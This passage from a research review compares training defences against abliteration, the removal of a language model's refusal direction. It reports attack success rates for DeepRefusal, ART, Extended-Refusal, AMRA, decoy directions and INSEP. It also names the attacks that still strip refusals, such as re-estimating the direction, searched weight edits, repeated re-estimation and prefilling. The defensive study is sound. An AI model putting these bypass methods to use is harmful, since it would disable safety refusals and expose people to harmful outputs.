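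The procedure randomly selects each layer with probability p, then selects each token within the chosen layers with the same probability. Xie and colleagues set p = 0.5, so on average, ablation reaches a quarter of layer-token pairs. In a 32-layer model, the residual stream at each token therefore loses its component along the refusal direction about eight times, and the layers in between can write that component back. With p = 1, ablation covers every layer and token, which is very close to a weight edit along the same direction.

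DeepRefusal projects out the refusal direction, whereas ReFAT shifts activations towards the harmless average. DeepRefusal's published loss applies the ablation to harmless prompts as well, so the model is also trained to give ordinary answers with the direction removed. Some training examples contain a harmful request and the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must refuse.

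Xie and colleagues attacked the finished models with the original model's direction and with one re-estimated on the defended model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent:

| Model | Undefended | DeepRefusal, original direction | DeepRefusal, re-estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

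On Llama 2, only removing the re-estimated direction worked, producing harmful answers to more than a third of the requests. In the same experiments, removing the original direction from a rerouted Llama 3 produced harmful answers to 48.0% of requests, but removing the re-estimated one produced them for 1.2%, so a thorough test needs to try both directions.

Training Llama 3 with different values of p shows how the protection develops:

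| p | ASR, original direction | ASR, re-estimated direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model had learned to refuse without the original direction but still depended on its replacement, so mild ablation apparently moved the refusal signal without making it robust. At p = 0.5, attacking the re-estimated direction no longer worked either. Perhaps no single direction carries the signal after enough ablation, but Xie and colleagues did not measure this. Differences of a few percentage points mean little here, because the paper reports both 0.2% and 3.3% for the same attack at p = 0.5.

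When training came closest to a full weight edit, the model refused nearly half of the requests in the last column, which are harmless but resemble dangerous ones. At p = 0.5, Llama 3's MMLU score barely changed, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Plain refusal training on the same data also lowered the MT-Bench score, to 6.27. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ReFAT lowered the same model's score by only about a quarter of a point.

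#### What happened with ReFAT's choice of directions

Xie and colleagues also trained versions of DeepRefusal that borrowed from ReFAT. An attack with the re-estimated direction succeeded on 75.8% of requests when they recomputed the directions during training, and on 77.4% when they used a separate direction for each layer. The attack had succeeded on 77.7% after training without any ablation, so neither version gained much from ablation on this test.

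This result gives a reason to doubt ReFAT's moving directions, but the experiment did not test ReFAT itself, and the choice of attack could also explain the result. The attack removes one direction from the whole model. DeepRefusal trains against exactly that, while a model trained with a different direction at each layer is never trained against it. Prefilling also succeeded 76.2% of the time against the version with recomputed directions, compared with 0.4% against the version with separate directions for each layer. Changing the source of the direction should not have undone the training on harmful openings, so something else may have gone wrong in the run with recomputed directions.

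### Simulating the weight edit during training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, mainly show that defences against harmful fine-tuning leave models open to simpler attacks. They also propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which edits the weights themselves during training. Each step has four parts:

1. ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer from a batch of harmful and harmless text.
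2. It tries an edit at each layer separately and keeps the edited copy that makes harmful answers most likely.
3. It calculates how to change the weights of that copy to make the harmful answers less likely.
4. It applies this change to the unedited model, along with a term meant to preserve ordinary behaviour.

The last part is a shortcut, because ART calculates the change for one set of weights and applies it to another. The same edit would delete any part of the change that lies along the removed direction, so some of the training may be wasted.

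The loss for harmful answers is the negative logarithm of their cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely they are under the model. Raising the cross-entropy from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.69, and so does raising it from 2 to 4. Each additional unit of cross-entropy therefore lowers the loss by less.

The three procedures differ at almost every step:

| | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
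| What training alters | Activations | Activations | Weights of a temporary copy |
| Direction | One per layer, recomputed every 4 steps | One for the model, fixed | Recomputed every step, from the worst layer |
| Extent | About three-quarters of the layers | A random quarter of layer and token combinations | One layer |
| Prompts affected | Harmful | Harmful and harmless | Harmful |
| Goal on harmful prompts | Refuse | Refuse, even after a harmful opening | Make the harmful answer unlikely |

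ART reduced the success rate of directional edits from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B, and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of a large set of edits produced a harmful answer, so these rates are higher than those for a single edited model of the kind people publish.

Adding ART to SEAM and TAR, two defences against harmful fine-tuning, lowered the attack success rate on Gemma from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. *Fool's Gold* puts the remaining escape rate in ART's own evaluation at 0.49 to 0.68, a range that includes edits combined with prefilling.

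In one test, the undefended Gemma refused none of the harmless instructions, but it refused 11% of them after ART. But when Kuo and colleagues added ART to TAR, these refusals fell from 13.5% to 5.0%, so ART's effect on them depends on the starting model. ART alone did not protect Llama against fine-tuning, as the attack's success rate was 76.6% before ART and 76.8% after.

#### An independent test of ART

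Brugere and colleagues retrained ART for their benchmark. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the harm score from .801 to .160 after difference-in-means removal, but only from .847 to .598 after an automated search over weight edits. It raised the harm score under prefilling from .101 to .302.

On Llama 3.2 1B, ART's harm scores were all .070 or lower, but the model often evaded the request. When asked how to hack into a corporate network, it replied that it wasn't sure what the user wanted but was happy to help. Brugere and colleagues worried that replies like this might lead to a harmful answer on the next turn. They followed up on 163 such replies, and none did. In 159 cases the model repeated its reply word for word.

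Evasive replies are consistent with ART's objective, which makes harmful answers unlikely without specifying what should replace them. Kuo and colleagues left out training on refusals because they found it made the model refuse more harmless requests. ReFAT trains the model to refuse, which should make evasive replies less likely.

Averaged over all attacks and models, the harm score was .352 with ART, .499 with no defense, and .586 with ReFAT. Training against a weight edit may therefore transfer better to other weight edits than training against a shift in the activations. The two methods also differ in their data and loss, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

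### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

Ordinary refusals are short and similar in style. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) argues that abliteration exploits this uniformity. Its method, Extended-Refusal, fine-tunes a model on refusals that spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Of the 10,000 training examples, 5,711 are ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Training involves no ablation and no estimate of the refusal direction.

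All three models in the experiment had a refusal score of 100 before abliteration. The table gives the results afterwards and the change in two measures of general ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Refusal score after the edit | Coherence after the edit | MMLU, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4, 41.8 | 16.7, 20.1 |
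| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0, 64.5 | 23.7, 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6, 54.4 | 26.7, 49.5 |

The edit failed to stop refusals but damaged two of the models. Perplexity nearly doubled on the smallest one, possibly because the estimated direction overlapped with features that this model uses for ordinary text.

The refusal direction is usually estimated from activations at the last token of the prompt. If the model forms its refusal over many later tokens, an edit based on that one position could miss part of it. ReFAT's loss also uses that position, so training ReFAT models on longer refusals might make them more robust. Training on longer refusals would also be a useful control, because some of the resistance in ablation-trained models could come from the refusals they learn to write.

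The evidence for Extended-Refusal is thin. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey, the Extended-Refusal paper tested only one kind of directional edit, did not compare the method with any other defence, and did not vary the training seed. Brugere and colleagues did not include the method in their own benchmark.

### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Truong's AMRA (2026) is designed to mislead attackers who use the difference in means to find the refusal direction. It replaces the activations that carry refusal with random aliases and adjusts later components to work with these aliases. In principle, the model behaves as before, but the attacker removes the wrong direction.

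Brugere and colleagues found that AMRA often broke the model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, no weight edit produced a harm score above .064, but only 54% of replies were coherent and MMLU accuracy fell from .782 to .663. On Llama 3.2 1B, 98.5% of replies were coherent, but the harm score reached .527. The low harm scores on Qwen are therefore weak evidence that the aliases protected refusal.

Tuning improved AMRA's results. The best of 100 trained versions on Qwen kept harm scores at .025 or below with 88% of replies coherent, though it still lost accuracy on MMLU. This result comes from a single training seed, but it suggests that AMRA can perform better than it does with its default settings.

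#### How decoy directions work

Muhamed, Diab and Smith present a more developed version of the idea in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO). They leave the original weights almost entirely alone and repurpose a few units in the multi-layer perceptrons that contribute little to the output. Each unit reads the prompt's component along the refusal direction, a, and writes a signal at right angles to it. The strength of that signal is proportional to:

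βa² × σ(βa)

Here β is an adjustable constant, and σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 for large negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. Suppose β is 1 and the component is 4 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. The decoy signals are then about 15.7 and 0.7, a difference of 15, while the refusal signals differ by only 3. An attacker who subtracts one group's average from the other's gets a vector that points mostly along the decoy direction.

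The paper proves a general bound on the damage. When one direction is removed, the overlap between that direction and refusal is at most the refusal part of the difference divided by the difference's total length. In the example, the total length is about 15.3, so the overlap is about 3/15.3, or 0.2, and removing the estimated direction would leave 98% of the length of a pure refusal signal.

Because a large decoy alone is not enough, DDO adjusts the decoy directions by gradient descent, using a loss that includes a simulated attack. At each step it re-estimates the difference-in-means direction on the defended model, ablates it and penalises any change in the output. With the simulated attack in the loss, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% without it, 72.3% with random decoys and 85.1% with no defence.

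Another term rewards the model for starting its reply with a refusal. Without this term, the model could begin with "Sure" and refuse later in the sentence, and attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time.

DDO kept the success rate of standard run-time ablation below 10% on models from six families. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 7.89 to 7.38, and its compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. A further edit to reduce over-refusal raised compliance to 99.2%. One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

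#### Run-time ablation compared with weight edits

Muhamed and colleagues also tested a released ReFAT version of Llama 3, and the result bears directly on whether ReFAT survives a weight edit:

| Defence on Llama 3 8B | ASR, run-time ablation | ASR, searched weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% |

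ReFAT stopped nearly all the run-time attacks and almost none of the weight edits. The run-time attack used a separate direction at each layer, as Yu and colleagues' own test did, so the gap fits the algebraic argument that resistance to one kind of attack does not guarantee resistance to the other. But the weight edit was also a stronger attack, because an automated search tried many versions and the table reports the most successful. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from editing weights and how much came from the search.

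The released model may also differ from the one Yu and colleagues described, because it complied with only 60.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while they reported 97.6% on a smaller set. A model that refuses so readily should have been harder to attack, but the attack still overcame its refusals.

#### Repeated re-estimation

An attacker can also remove one estimated direction, estimate a new one on the altered model, and repeat. Once the decoy is gone, a new estimate can point to the refusal signal that the decoy hid. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the bound covers only a fixed estimate.

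Muhamed and colleagues repeated this cycle up to eight times on Llama 3. The highest success rate was 75% against circuit breakers, 65% against DDO, 60% against ReFAT and 58% against RepBend, another method that trains a model's activations to change on harmful content. After eight rounds, the MT-Bench score was 5.82 for DDO but only 4.01 for ReFAT, so some of ReFAT's resistance came from a drop in quality. They conclude that sustained re-estimation "remains a challenge for all evaluated defenses".

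Using several decoys helps against an attacker who removes several directions, but makes each decoy weaker. If the total strength is 10, four equal decoys at right angles have a strength of 10/√4 = 5 each. In one experiment, going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of removing a single direction from 10% to 27%, and lowered the success rate of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%. A developer has to choose the number of decoys without knowing how many directions an attacker will remove.

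DDO's threat model also assumes that the attacker does not have the original model, so the developer has to apply DDO before the first release, as with ReFAT.

### Removing the signal that the attacker measures

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, shrinks the difference between harmful and harmless activations instead of hiding it behind a decoy. Its main loss measures separability along the current difference in means:

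separability = (gap between the averages)² / (variance of harmful prompts + variance of harmless prompts)

If the gap is 5 and each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 25/2 = 12.5. Reducing the gap to 0.5 lowers it to 0.125. Halving every activation would leave the separability unchanged, because the squared gap and the variances would all fall to a quarter. The model therefore can't satisfy the loss just by shrinking its activations.

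INSEP recomputes the refusal direction for every batch but never ablates it. Its loss includes a term, absent from ReFAT's, that shrinks the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. From each large batch, it picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to tell apart, so that training concentrates on the signal that remains. Three other terms preserve the original model's refusals, preserve its answers to harmless prompts, and train it to refuse even after an agreeable opening. Because the model has to keep refusing while the difference in means shrinks, training pushes it to base refusal on something else.

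#### Which parts of the training matter

Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B with individual parts missing. The table gives the harm score after three kinds of weight edit:

| Version | Difference-in-means removal | Removal of several local directions | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | .801 | .197 | .847 |
| Full INSEP | .052 | .076 | .076 |
| Without the separability term | .381 | .391 | .439 |
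| Without the prefilling term | .270 | .129 | .181 |

Dropping the separability term raised the harm score after difference-in-means removal from .052 to .381, so the term clearly contributes. The undefended score was .801, so more than half of the improvement remained without the term. Some of that could come from the choice of prompts, which still favoured the most separable ones, but when Brugere and colleagues also chose prompts at random, the score rose only to .430. Training on refusals and harmless answers alone therefore gives considerable protection against this edit.

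Without the separability term, the same training made the model more vulnerable to the removal of several local directions, with a score of .391 compared with .197 for the undefended model. A defence can therefore look much better against one directional edit and worse against another. The separability term made no difference against a variant that restores a reference value after removing the direction, because harm was low with or without it.

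The prefilling term also helped against weight edits, although it does not involve the refusal direction. By contrast, when DeepRefusal was trained without harmful openings, removing the re-estimated direction still failed on every request, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time.

Adding INSEP's prefilling term to ReFAT lowered the harm score under prefilling from .532 to .199 on Qwen. Even with this term, ReFAT left the model more vulnerable to prefilling than the undefended model, which scored .101.

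#### Benchmark scores and the attacks left untested

Brugere and colleagues combine harm, quality and knowledge into one score:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest of coherence, directness and the share of harmless prompts not refused × share of MMLU accuracy retained

A model with a harm score of .1, a lowest quality measure of .9 and no loss on MMLU would have a composite score of .81. INSEP averaged .799 across eight models, compared with .563 for representation rerouting, the next best, and .469 for the undefended models. INSEP's average harm score was .083. With only the most damaging attack on each model counted, INSEP's composite fell to .741, and ART came second with .403.

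INSEP was weaker on some models. On Mistral 7B its average composite was .629, and on Phi-4 it refused about 22% of harmless test prompts. It also gave no meaningful protection against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful training on Llama 3.2 1B, the INSEP model had a harm score of .717, compared with .727 for the undefended model.

These are strong results against directional edits, but the same people designed INSEP and the benchmark. The prompts used to estimate the direction also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, though INSEP still resisted the attacks when the direction came from unrelated prompts.

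The token position where the attacker measures the refusal direction matters more. INSEP normally reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, attackers who could also choose among the four preceding tokens reached a harm score of .328 in the worst case. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered this to .133 but took more than three times as many steps. ReFAT may have the same weakness.

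Brugere and colleagues state that they did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model. They say INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder, but does not guarantee protection against every attacker. The gradient search that Wollschläger and colleagues used on undefended models would be one way to test re-optimisation, because it does not need the difference in means that INSEP removes.
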